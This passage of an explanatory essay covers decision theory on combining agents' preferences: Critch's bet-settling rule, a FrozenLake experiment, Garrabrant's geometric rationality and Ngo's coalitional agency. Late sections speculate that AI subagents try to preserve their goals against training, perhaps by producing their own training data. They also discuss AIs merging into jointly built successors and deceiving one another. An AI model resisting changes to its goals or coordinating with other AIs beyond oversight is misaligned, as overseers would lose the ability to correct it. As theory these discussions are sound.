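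The weights shift by the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, and Critch used this in his proof. He imagined a coin toss that nobody sees. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the right one to maximise. With probability w₂, the same holds for Bob. A machine that maximises expected utility in this imaginary world is Pareto optimal in the real one, and the shifting weights are its changing beliefs about the toss. Critch acknowledged that this setup mixes up what is true with what is good. He speculated that a person who combined several outlooks this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

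### One rainy day, then another

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and each day Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.3. If the first day is rainy, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to add up to 1. A second rainy day multiplies these by 0.9 and 0.3 again, which gives 0.675 and 0.075, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled.

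| Weather so far | Alice's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None observed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One rainy day | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Two rainy days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One dry day | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| One rainy day and one dry day | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both accept this in advance because each expects to gain influence. Alice expects her weight after one day to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. Bob expects his to average 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also about 0.69. If the robot divides the cake after one day, Alice gets all of it if it rained and Bob gets all of it otherwise. Alice expects 27 and Bob expects 21, so both prefer this to an equal split.

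Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compared the rule to a bet on trivia. Two people might bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, although neither would base any important decision on the answer. Whoever holds the stakes then has to use Jackson's birth year to decide who gets the money. Critch and Russell showed that the rule works for any number of principals, and pointed out that contracts between people with different beliefs will also tend to settle bets, whether or not anyone intends this.

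After a rainy day, Bob gets no cake and would rather go back to sharing equally. He may not think he was wrong. If he still gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3, he will attribute the first day to bad luck. After two rainy days, the machine will favor Alice over him by nine to one. Critch and Russell therefore added the condition that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets.

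Over a long period, one principal can lose nearly all of their weight. Each rainy day triples the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, and each dry day divides it by seven. These effects balance if it rains on about 64 per cent of days. If it rains on 70 per cent of days, both principals are wrong, but Alice's weight still approaches 1.

Economists had already found this pattern in markets. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) showed that in any Pareto optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends only on beliefs and discount factors, which measure patience. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through a case in which two traders share a fixed supply of goods. Each trader's share of wealth changes by the same formula as the weights in the table, and the trader whose beliefs are further from the truth ends up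 with almost nothing.

Differences in patience have a similar effect without any bet. If Alice cares more about the distant future than Bob does, an efficient machine gives her more weight in later years than in earlier ones. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that combining such objectives consistently requires non-Markovian rewards, which depend on the history and not just on the current situation.

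### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid called FrozenLake, which has two goals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move fails with probability 0.2 and sends the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

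In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent initially headed for goal 2, but by the ninth frame, after eight successful moves, it had turned towards goal 1. Principal 1 had given those successes a probability of 1 and Principal 2 a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of the weights had shifted by a factor of about six in Principal 1's favour.

In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A weight of zero can never recover, so a principal who enters such an agreement with a belief it holds as certain risks permanently losing all influence over the agent.

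To find out when the losing principal would notice, Desai and colleagues also simulated the rest of the journey 100 times at each step of both runs, under that principal's beliefs, and averaged the rewards. In the first run, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then fell sharply. In the second, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed after the first move. Desai and colleagues noted that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, but the principals in their experiment could not.

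The experiment confirms little more than that an agent can carry out the rule. It uses a small grid whose state the agent sees completely, although the theory is about agents that see only part of the world. One conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* wanted tests in richer environments. Another objected to the name, because the agent plans with models it has from the start and does not learn from rewards.

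### No gaps, but no fixed utility function

The machine's observations give it definite weights, so it can compare any two actions at any point, and its policy has no preferential gaps. But no fixed weighting of Alice's and Bob's utilities explains what it does, since it gives the cake to Alice after a rainy day and to Bob after a dry one.

We can describe the machine with a single utility function if we let that function depend on the weather. The machine then behaves as if rain had a probability of 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, and as if Alice's utility had a weight of 0.75 after rain and 0.125 after a dry day. This resembles adding the route to the description of Wentworth's traveller. This utility function assigns the same division of the cake different values in different weather, which neither principal does. The probability of 0.6 is also arbitrary, because we could choose another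 and adjust the utilities to match. The machine avoids Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish's result because its choices satisfy the Pareto condition but don't separate into one belief and one set of tastes.

Shifting weights can even imitate a veto committee. Suppose David and John, the pair in Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example, get the same offers as before but disagree about whether they will start with mushroom or anchovy. David gives mushroom a probability of 1/4, and John gives it 3/4. (David values mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy at 1, 2 and 3, and John at 2, 3 and 1.) A machine that gives them equal weights at the outset behaves as follows:

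- If it starts with mushroom, the weights become 1/4 for David and 3/4 for John. Mushroom is worth 1.75 and anchovy 1.5, so it refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy.
- If it starts with anchovy, the weights are the other way around. Anchovy is worth 2.5 and pepperoni 2.25, so it refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni.
- It accepts pepperoni for mushroom, which both of them want.

The committee makes exactly these trades when both members keep their vetoes. Keeping the vetoes is therefore already Pareto optimal, so given these beliefs, no contract about pizza alone appeals to both members. Wentworth and Lorell's argument works only if the subagents have sufficiently similar beliefs or have something else to bet, such as money.

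The sweetening test can still distinguish the machine from the committee. If the anchovy pizza came with a bonus worth 0.3 to each of them, the machine would give up the mushroom pizza for it, since 1.8 is more than 1.75. In the committee, John would veto the swap until the bonus reached 1.

### What the agreement takes for granted

Critch assumed that the principals know each other's beliefs, and that neither wants to change their mind after learning what the other thinks. Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities can't have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and still disagree, so Alice and Bob must have started from different probabilities. If Bob instead suspects that Alice has seen a weather forecast, he should move towards her probability before he agrees to anything. Critch suggested that principals might trade information for weight,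 but left the procedure for later work.

He also did not solve the problem of honesty. In the cake example, Bob can gain by misstating his beliefs, although one of the conference reviewers thought the rule discourages cheating because a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts the observations well. Suppose the robot will divide the cake after one day, and Bob claims that rain has a probability of 0.5 when he believes 0.3. After a rainy day, the weights are 0.9 to 0.5, or about 0.64 and 0.36, so the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Alice. After a dry day, Bob still gets everything. By his real beliefs he now expects 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27 instead of 21, while Alice expects only 18, which is less than she would get from always splitting the cake. Another reviewer noted that even honest principals may struggle to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule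 to work.

The rule also does not determine the initial weights. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to build it. Critch observed that each principal must get at least as much as they would without a deal. He also noted that setting the weights may not be enough to ensure this, because several policies can maximise the same weighted sum. The reviewer who doubted that people could state their beliefs also thought that many would reject an efficient deal for a fairer one.

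Enforcement is a further problem, especially for subagents that have no court to appeal to. Suppose Bob can walk away after a rainy day and still claim half the cake. He will keep to the agreement only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 20. If the penalty is smaller, Alice has no reason to sign, because she would have to honour the bet on dry days and could not collect on rainy ones. QuantEcon's lecture likewise assumes that something forces the traders to deliver what they promised. Critch and Russell listed, as a case for future work, principals who keep some control over the machine.

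### Whether gains from betting are real gains

Some economists doubt that we should count the benefits of such bets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argued that trades based on different tastes are good because tastes can't be wrong, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs shows that somebody is mistaken. They proposed to count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single shared belief could also lead everyone to prefer it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice prefers it to an equal split only if she thinks the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks it is below 1/3.

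Their test still allows people to share risks. In one example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 0.9 chance of success, and an investor thinks the chance is 0.3. He puts in $1 million for half of the profits, because he can afford the risk and she can't. The deal passes the test because both would still make it if they shared either belief.

The cake bet is wasteful on any belief between Alice's and Bob's. For example, if the probability of red is 0.9, the bet gives Alice 27 on average and Bob 3. The robot could instead ignore the colour, giving Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and splitting it otherwise, which would still give Alice 27 on average but give Bob 6.

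This criticism matters more to whether a designer should build a machine that settles bets than to whether subagents would agree to such a machine. Alice and Bob each still expect to gain, because each believes the other is mistaken. But a designer who cares about how things turn out has a reason to prefer a rule that ignores such bets.

One alternative is to respect the members' agreement only when it doesn't depend on different beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues describe an earlier result of this kind, in which the group averages its members' probabilities and their utilities separately. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) surveys such rules, including one by Dietrich that takes a geometric mean of the probabilities, which keeps the group's belief consistent with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. For Alice and Bob, the chance of rain is 0.6 under the ordinary average and about 0.66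 under the geometric mean. With equal weights, either rule gives the robot a fixed utility function, and the robot splits the cake whatever the weather.

Other economists avoid choosing a belief for the group. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) call an allocation efficient only if it is efficient under every weighted average of the members' beliefs, and inefficient only if it is inefficient under every one. The cake bet is inefficient by this criterion, but they acknowledge that the criterion ranks only some allocations, so a group relying on it alone would have incomplete preferences again.

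## Geometric rationality and coalitional agency

The machine in Critch's theory gives a principal more weight after events that the principal predicted well. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a composite agent that gives a subagent less weight as that subagent's prospects improve. He called such an agent geometrically rational. Its preferences are complete, unlike a veto committee's, but they violate the independence axiom, so it isn't an expected utility maximiser either.

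### A geometric mean of expected utilities

Suppose the agent has utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. It scores a lottery L by finding the average of each utility function under L, and then taking the weighted geometric mean of those averages:

G(L) = E[u₁]^w₁ × E[u₂]^w₂ × …

The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher score. With two functions of equal weight, the score is the square root of the product of the two averages, so ranking lotteries by the product gives the same result. With only one function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

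This is closely related to the Nash bargaining solution. If we measure each utility from the disagreement point, the lottery with the highest score under equal weights is the Nash solution. Unequal weights act like the exponents that represent bargaining power. However, Nash's theory selects an outcome from a feasible set, while Garrabrant's agent ranks all lotteries.

Garrabrant explained the formula with a veil of ignorance, behind which someone chooses for a group without knowing which member they are. A utilitarian in this position takes the ordinary average over possible identities. Garrabrant instead takes the geometric mean over identities and keeps the ordinary average for uncertainty about the world. An option that leaves any member with an expected utility of zero therefore scores zero, however much the others gain, which gives every member something like a veto over such options.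 When every member's expected utility is above zero, a large enough gain to one member can outweigh a loss to another.

The formula depends on where each member's zero lies. Multiplying all of a member's utilities by ten doesn't change how the formula ranks options, but adding a constant to them can. Bargainers can use the disagreement point as the zero. A single mind may have no obvious equivalent of a disagreement point, and Garrabrant acknowledged that his approach works best for quantities with a natural zero, such as money.

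### Alice and Bob choose a city

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, again called Alice and Bob, who must decide where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. They think there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gave no utilities, but the story fits values for Atlanta, Boston and California of 4, 2 and 2 for Alice and 1, 3 and 10 for Bob.

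| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.68 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

If California is not an option, the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. If there is an 80 per cent chance of California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback. This violates the independence axiom, under which adding the same chance of California to both options cannot change which one they prefer.

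The couple reverses its preference because its implicit weights change. Choosing Atlanta over Boston gives Alice 2 more units of utility and Bob 2 fewer, so the choice depends on whose utility counts for more. A small gain to one spouse raises the product by that gain multiplied by the other spouse's expected utility. Under the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 2.4 and Bob 8.2, so a unit of Alice's utility counts about 3.4 times as much as a unit of Bob's. Because Bob already does well on average, the couple favors Alice in the less likely case.

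The same rule can make the couple strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. Suppose California is not an option, and they go to Atlanta with probability 1/4 and Boston otherwise. Each then has an expected utility of 2.5, and the product is 6.25, which is higher than the 6 they get from going to Boston for certain. An expected utility maximiser never has such a preference, because the average of two numbers can't exceed both of them.

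All of this depends on averaging utilities before multiplying them. If the couple multiplied their utilities for each city and then averaged the products, the plan with Boston as the fallback would score 17.2 and the plan with Atlanta 16.8. They would then be maximising the average of a single function, the product, so they would choose Boston as the fallback whatever the chance of California. They would also be ordinary expected-utility maximisers if they averaged the logarithm of the product. Kelly betting, which maximises the average logarithm of a gambler's wealth, therefore satisfies independence, although Garrabrant discusses it alongside his own rule.

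### The Dutch book objection

Garrabrant considered the objection that a couple like this can lose money for nothing. Suppose they choose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, and no job offer arrives. Someone then offers to swap Atlanta for Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they prefer Boston by 6 to 4, so they pay. Their overall plan was then California if possible and otherwise Boston less a penny, but they could have kept the penny by choosing Boston as the fallback at the start.

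He replied that the couple should turn the offer down. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that gave Bob a large expected gain, and they still act on that reason when the gain doesn't arrive. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. Garrabrant extended this to agreements nobody made. If the job in California had seemed certain and then vanished overnight, the couple might never have discussed a fallback, but they could still ask what they would have agreed to and go to Atlanta.

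This reply protects the couple from the loss, but like the agents Thornley and Petersen describe, the couple can no longer decide by looking only at its present options. Two couples with the same tastes, both choosing between Atlanta and Boston, will go to different cities if one couple used to have a good chance of going to California.

Hypothetical agreements make it harder to say which past chances count. Bob and Alice may both have missed several good jobs before this one. A similar problem arises in work on moral uncertainty, where the Nash solution's recommendation can depend on whether the parties bargain over all their decisions together or over each one separately. Bargaining over everything together allows more trades, but it is impractical, and its result depends heavily on how likely the parties thought each situation was.

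A reader objected that Bob still wants to live in Boston after the offer falls through, and that the promise only changes his options to Atlanta or "Boston with an upset Alice". Garrabrant answered that he was describing the couple's preferences. He asked why anyone who grants that Bob has preferences, despite his conflicting desires, should deny that the couple has them.

The same reader thought Alice and Bob could do better with insurance. Suppose Bob can give up 1.1 units of his utility to raise Alice's by 2.2, perhaps by taking over chores she dislikes more than he does. If California falls through, they can go to Boston and Bob can compensate her. Alice then gets 4.2 and Bob 1.9, so both do better than in Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. He had deliberately chosen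 a decision so large that full compensation might be impossible.

### One utility function that depends on facts

Another critic argued that the example gives no reason to abandon independence. If we include the job offer in the description of each outcome, "Atlanta after the offer failed" and "Atlanta with no offer" are different outcomes. A single utility function can then rank Atlanta above Boston if the offer failed and below Boston if there was never an offer. The critic found this cleaner than a preference between cities that depends on the agent's own beliefs, and asked what a geometrically rational agent really cares about.

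The critic is right about any one problem, and the argument doesn't even need the extra fact. If a unit of Alice's utility counts 3.4 times as much as a unit of Bob's, the weighted totals are about 16.8 for California, 14.6 for Atlanta and 9.8 for Boston. A maximiser with these fixed values would choose exactly the couple's plan.

The difficulty is that the couple might face a range of problems. Suppose they must pick one fallback city without tossing a coin. If the chance of an offer is 5 per cent, they choose Boston by 6.7 to 5.7, and if it is 20 per cent, they choose Atlanta by 10.1 to 8.8. They switch at a chance of one in nine. When no offer arrives, the facts are the same in both cases. To reproduce these choices, a utility function would have to depend on how likely the offer had been as well as on whether it arrived. That is possible, but as with Wentworth's traveller, a fine enough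 description of outcomes can make almost any pattern of choice consistent. Such a function would also bring back the dependence on beliefs that the critic wanted to remove.

Another objection relies on Harsanyi's theorem. One reader inferred from it that only a weighted sum of the members' utilities should be called the group's preferences. Other rules may be useful when members can lie or can't calculate everything, but the reader thought these should be called mechanisms or institutions, and worried that calling them a rival kind of rationality would confuse people.

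The theorem can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that the group satisfies independence, and Garrabrant denies that it must. A group that uses the geometric rule can keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, but the theorem implies that it can't also keep independence unless the rule happens to agree with a weighted sum.

*Geometric UDT* (2025) divides an agent's prior beliefs into hypotheses and treats the hypotheses as the bargainers. The disagreement point is what the agent would do if it updated on its evidence in the usual way, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that point. The essay credits Garrabrant for the inspiration but claims that its agent, unlike his, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

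### Whether a group should prefer a coin toss

Independence also rules out a strict preference for tossing a coin, but some mergers seem to require such a preference. A reader of Garrabrant's argument recalled an example in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. To avoid a war, they consider building a joint successor.

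Suppose the successor could succeed at making paperclips with probability 0.90 or staples with probability 0.91. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it always makes staples, and the paperclip AI has no reason to join. With other weights, it still makes only staples, makes only paperclips or is indifferent between them. Choosing by a fair coin toss would give the paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.45 and the staple AI 0.455. The geometric rule ranks the toss strictly above committing to either product, which would leave one AI with nothing. Another reader suggested that the AIs toss a coin that both trust and then build a maximiser for the winner.

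In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) treats this preference as a fault in the Nash solution. When an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash solution is to toss a coin, and it excludes giving the item directly to either person. If the arbitrator's own preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the toss is worth the average of the two direct allocations, so the arbitrator can't prefer it to both.

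Peitler thinks the coin toss appeals to us for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome. People may enjoy being treated equally in public, and a toss is a natural way to break a tie and stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, Peitler asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. Fairness then means giving everyone equal consideration, which doesn't require everyone to expect an equal result.

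That argument has some force for an arbitrator who ranks the outcomes, but less for the two AIs, which have no arbitrator. The paperclip AI wants the toss because it would otherwise get nothing from the merger. Neither AI has to think the toss is better from some shared point of view.

Peitler's alternative is the relative utilitarian solution. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best feasible outcome for that party, and then maximises the sum. Six conditions single it out:

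- The solution is Pareto optimal.
- Rescaling a party's utility doesn't change it.
- In a symmetric problem, the set of chosen outcomes is symmetric too.
- An outcome that is chosen when lotteries are unavailable is still chosen when they become available.
- If two outcomes are both chosen and lotteries are available, any lottery between them is chosen as well.
- Removing unchosen outcomes changes nothing, as long as each party's best feasible outcome is as good as before.

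The last condition is a weaker version of Nash's requirement about removing alternatives, since the original requirement conflicts with the other five conditions. For two parties, the proof begins with a symmetric problem whose only Pareto optimal outcomes are (1, x) and (x, 1). Symmetry requires the solution to include both. When lotteries are allowed, the solution keeps both outcomes and adds every mixture of them, forming a line segment on which the utilities add up to 1 + x. Any other two-party problem can be rescaled to fit under such a line and touch it where the sum of utilities is highest. The weakened condition then makes those points the solution.

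For the married couple, this rule avoids a strict preference for coin tosses but still produces the reversal. With 0 as the disagreement point and no chance of California, Alice's best outcome is worth 4 and Bob's 3, so Boston scores 2/4 + 3/3 = 1.5 and Atlanta about 1.33. With an 80 per cent chance of California, the best plan for Bob is worth 8.6 to him. The plan with Atlanta as the fallback then scores 2.4/4 + 8.2/8.6, or about 1.55, and the plan with Boston scores 1.5. The couple therefore switches its fallback to Atlanta, as Garrabrant's rule also recommends.

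Peitler allows for this by requiring only that the choice in each bargaining problem fit some von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, which can differ between problems. If the job offer falls through and the couple bargains again, the rule selects Boston, so a couple that uses it still needs some way to keep to its earlier plan. Only weights that are the same in every problem remove the reversal completely, and such weights don't depend on how well Bob already expected to do.

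### A cake for two

Richard Ngo drew on Garrabrant's work in a broader account of composite agents and gave a simpler example of what fixed weights leave out. Two agents each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whichever of them has the higher weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

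This happens because the possible divisions form a straight Pareto frontier, so maximizing a weighted sum either selects an end of the line or leaves every point on it tied. *Total utilitarianism is fine* points out that maximizing a weighted geometric mean can select any point on such a line. If Alice has weight w and Bob has 1 − w, the mean is highest when Alice gets a share w of the cake, so equal weights give each of them half.

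Garrabrant's rule nevertheless ranks cutting the cake in half and tossing a coin for the whole cake equally, because each agent expects 1/2 either way. Ngo is partly concerned that whoever loses the toss gets nothing from keeping the agreement and has a strong reason to break it.

A reader replied that Ngo had not taken linear utility seriously. Suppose the pair's resources can make ten cakes for one of them or eight for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who could get ten. Splitting the resources equally gives each an average of 4.5 cakes. A merged agent with equal weights gives everything to the one who could get ten, so each averages 5. Both should prefer this in advance, even though one of them will get no cake.

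Ngo agreed with the arithmetic but thought the deal would fail under less ideal conditions. Each agent has a reason to misstate the cost of supplying it, and to leave if it learns it will get no more cake. Outsiders can also influence the division. If an ally of Alice's offers the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, a merged agent that minimises costs may start spending Bob's resources on Alice. Standard theory treats these problems as practical details, but Ngo takes them as evidence that a group shouldn't aim to become one expected utility maximiser.

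### Goals that bargain within one mind

Ngo's account also covers a single mind whose goals change. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he considered a medieval believer whose most important goal is to get to heaven, and who later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. Keeping the goal unchanged would mean acting on increasingly strained hypotheticals in which heaven exists. It would make more sense to drop the goal or adapt it, for example into avoiding torture in this life. An agent that learns therefore has to balance protecting its old goals against fitting them into its new picture of the world.

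Ngo proposed treating this as bargaining, under three assumptions. The first is that the agent's goals are subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. The second is that the agent has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and that this goal bargains with the others. The third is that outside incentives don't dictate the agent's behaviour, but do affect the subagents' bargaining positions and how easily they can make binding agreements.

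Ngo acknowledged that each assumption is open to doubt. It is speculative to assume that part of an AI understands its situation, especially a part that handles something simple. An AI may also have little control over how training changes its goals, although he thought it might gain some, for instance by producing its own training data.

If the picture is right, old goals can keep their influence after the agent outgrows them. Ngo compared this to the way his childhood goals still influence him. He can easily honour them because he now has far more resources than he did as a child, so he expects smarter agents to find more bargains of this kind.

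How to make the bargains binding is an unsolved problem. A later version of an agent may lose a lot by keeping an old promise, especially if the earlier version was badly mistaken, and nobody outside the agent can enforce it. The earlier version may also have been too limited to predict whether its successors would comply. Ngo suggests, as an idea to investigate, that an agent that breaks its predecessors' promises can't expect its successors to keep the promises it makes, so all the versions may benefit from a habit of loyalty. The argument has a clear gap, because a successor can keep the promises it likes and break the others.

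### Bargaining over procedures

In 2025, Ngo developed the idea further by proposing that a coalition's members bargain over a procedure for making decisions. In bargaining theory, members usually bargain over outcomes. A group that will face many decisions would then have to choose an outcome for every situation that might arise, and it can't foresee them all. A decision procedure would also cover situations that nobody considered.

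He wanted procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following them honestly. A weighted sum of utilities is not incentive-compatible when the only way to learn the subagents' utilities is to ask, because they can exaggerate. His candidates include giving each subagent its own area of responsibility, letting subagents vote, choosing a subagent at random for each decision, and letting one subagent choose which other subagent to put in charge.

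His favourite example is the rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Each can guarantee at least half the cake by their own standards, and nobody has to compare utilities. However, the rule isn't completely strategy-proof. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob only wants chocolate. She can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets nearly three quarters of the cake.

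Peitler shows that a sum of utilities can also come out of a game in which nobody has a reason to cheat, if the parties know each other's utilities. Each party proposes an outcome and claims a number for how good it is for each party. If everyone makes the same proposal, it takes effect. If there are two competing proposals, the parties vote in turn on the one with the higher total. A party that votes against it can impose its own favourite outcome with a probability equal to the number claimed for that party, and otherwise the talks fail. Rejecting the proposal is therefore worth exactly that number to the party, so it will reject a proposal that overstates how good the outcome is for it.

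In equilibrium the parties agree on an outcome with the highest normalised sum that leaves each of them better off than no deal. An arbitrator can run this game without knowing anyone's utilities. This weakens Ngo's case that sums are unworkable, but doesn't answer it for subagents that know little about one another. The game also doesn't settle how to divide the cake, because every division has the same total and any division that gives both parties something can be an equilibrium.

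In Ngo's fuller model, subagents make predictions by trading in an internal prediction market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value. For the vote, he suggested random ballots, where an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose Alice and Bob have one vote each, and each values their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Each expects 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.7 if both vote for the compromise.

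Ngo hoped that such swaps would build compromises between larger and larger groups. But if Alice votes for the compromise and Bob secretly doesn't, he expects 0.85 and she expects 0.35, so the swap needs enforcement, like the pizza contract. Ngo also noted that members may start from extreme positions to win more concessions.

Ngo conjectured that ideal bargaining among expected utility maximisers would often lead to something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. He cited Critch's result as partial support, because subagents that bet their influence on their predictions behave much like traders in a prediction market. No proof of the conjecture exists, and he described the work as vague and tentative.

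One critic thought the whole construction was unnecessary, because an individual agent could choose to listen to other agents and do what their coalition would endorse. Ngo compared this to removing companies from economics because individuals could sign the same contracts separately. Individuals may be able to do that in principle, but leaving companies out makes it harder to study things that happen at the company level, such as a fight over a company's policies.

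### Power, trust and secure joint construction

The most direct objection to Ngo's proposal is the Pareto argument for merging. A reader applied it to two AIs, arguing that any merger that captures every joint gain produces an expected utility maximiser. Where the Pareto frontier is flat, the AIs may need to toss a coin to choose among maximisers, but the reader expected most real frontiers to be curved.

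Ngo replied with the example of a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. If Alice buys a house in Atlanta before hearing that Bob has accepted a job in Boston, their choices conflict and both lose. They could avoid this by putting Bob in charge of everything, if he agreed to give proper weight to Alice's interests. But once Bob has all the power, he no longer has a reason to keep the agreement. Alice may sensibly prefer to keep some decisions for herself and accept an occasional mistake. Ngo thinks democracies accept the drawbacks of political competition for the same reason.

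The reader's frontier therefore includes every merged agent that someone could describe, while Ngo's includes only the agents that the existing parties can build and trust, given that each party must keep enough power to protect itself. A divided committee can be inefficient by the reader's standard and still be the best its members can achieve.

A reader replied with a way to close that gap, called secure joint construction, and credited it to Tim Freeman. Suppose agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs a certain program. Both agents monitor the construction of a new agent that runs the program, and A then hands the new agent all its resources and shuts down. B doesn't have to trust A's word because it watched the replacement being built. Two AIs could use the same method to build a shared successor that neither secretly controls.

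Ngo accepted that this would work for programs with an explicit utility function, which the parties could inspect and combine. It helps much less if the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret. B can then verify every number in the network without knowing what the new agent will do. Even with an explicit function, A could have changed its goals beforehand to get better terms.

The reader suggested that AIs might infer each other's original goals from records of their training, or develop ways to reveal their inner workings to one another. Ngo doubted that an agent could reliably detect deception by an equally intelligent agent, because agents that get better at detecting deception also get better at deceiving. So the case for coalitions over mergers depends partly on how well agents can verify each other. Better verification would make a complete merger easier, and Ngo's argument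 would then apply to fewer agents.

Another reader doubted that coalitions would last even without such methods, since the subagents might pick a leader at random and let it rule. In the voting example, that would give each subagent an expected 0.5, less than the 0.7 from the compromise. Ngo granted that coalitions can collapse this way, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but argued that such countries tend to lose out to those that don't. The reader suspected that this might not hold once most human work is automated.

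### When every member can gain

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat some of these ideas mathematically, though for a rather different kind of agent. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which serves as both its predictions and its goals. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They chose this measure because language models are trained to assign a high log-probability to the text that actually occurs.

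Logarithmic pooling combines several agents by taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. It raises each member's probability for an outcome to a power equal to that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. Garrabrant instead takes a geometric mean of expected utilities. Because each member's utility here is the logarithm of its probability, multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the utilities with fixed weights, as Harsanyi did.

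A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. For example, suppose two subagents with equal weights decide what a person has for dinner.

| Dinner | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Ordinary average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 |
| Sushi | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Curry | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

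With natural logarithms, each subagent's expected utility is −0.375 on its own. Logarithmic pooling raises this to −0.360 for both, while the ordinary average lowers it to −0.417.

Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never benefit some members without harming others. In their formula, a member's gain equals the entropy of its own distribution (a measure of how spread out it is), minus the entropy of the group's distribution, minus a penalty for the distance between the two. Every member can gain only if the group's distribution is less spread out than each member's. An ordinary average can't meet this condition because it is always at least as spread out as its members' distributions are on average.

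Logarithmic pooling can meet this condition, but only with three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, the group's probability for pizza lies between the members' probabilities. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, pooling helps the member at 0.6 and hurts the member at 0.9. If the members favour different dinners, both lose. With a third outcome, the pool can move probability away from options the members disagree on and towards one they all like.

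Some subagents can't both benefit from joining the same group, whatever their weights. Suppose one gives pizza a probability of 0.8 and another gives sushi 0.8, with each giving 0.1 to each of the other two dinners. Each gains only if the group has its favourite more than 80 per cent of the time, which is impossible for both. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which an agent benefits from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

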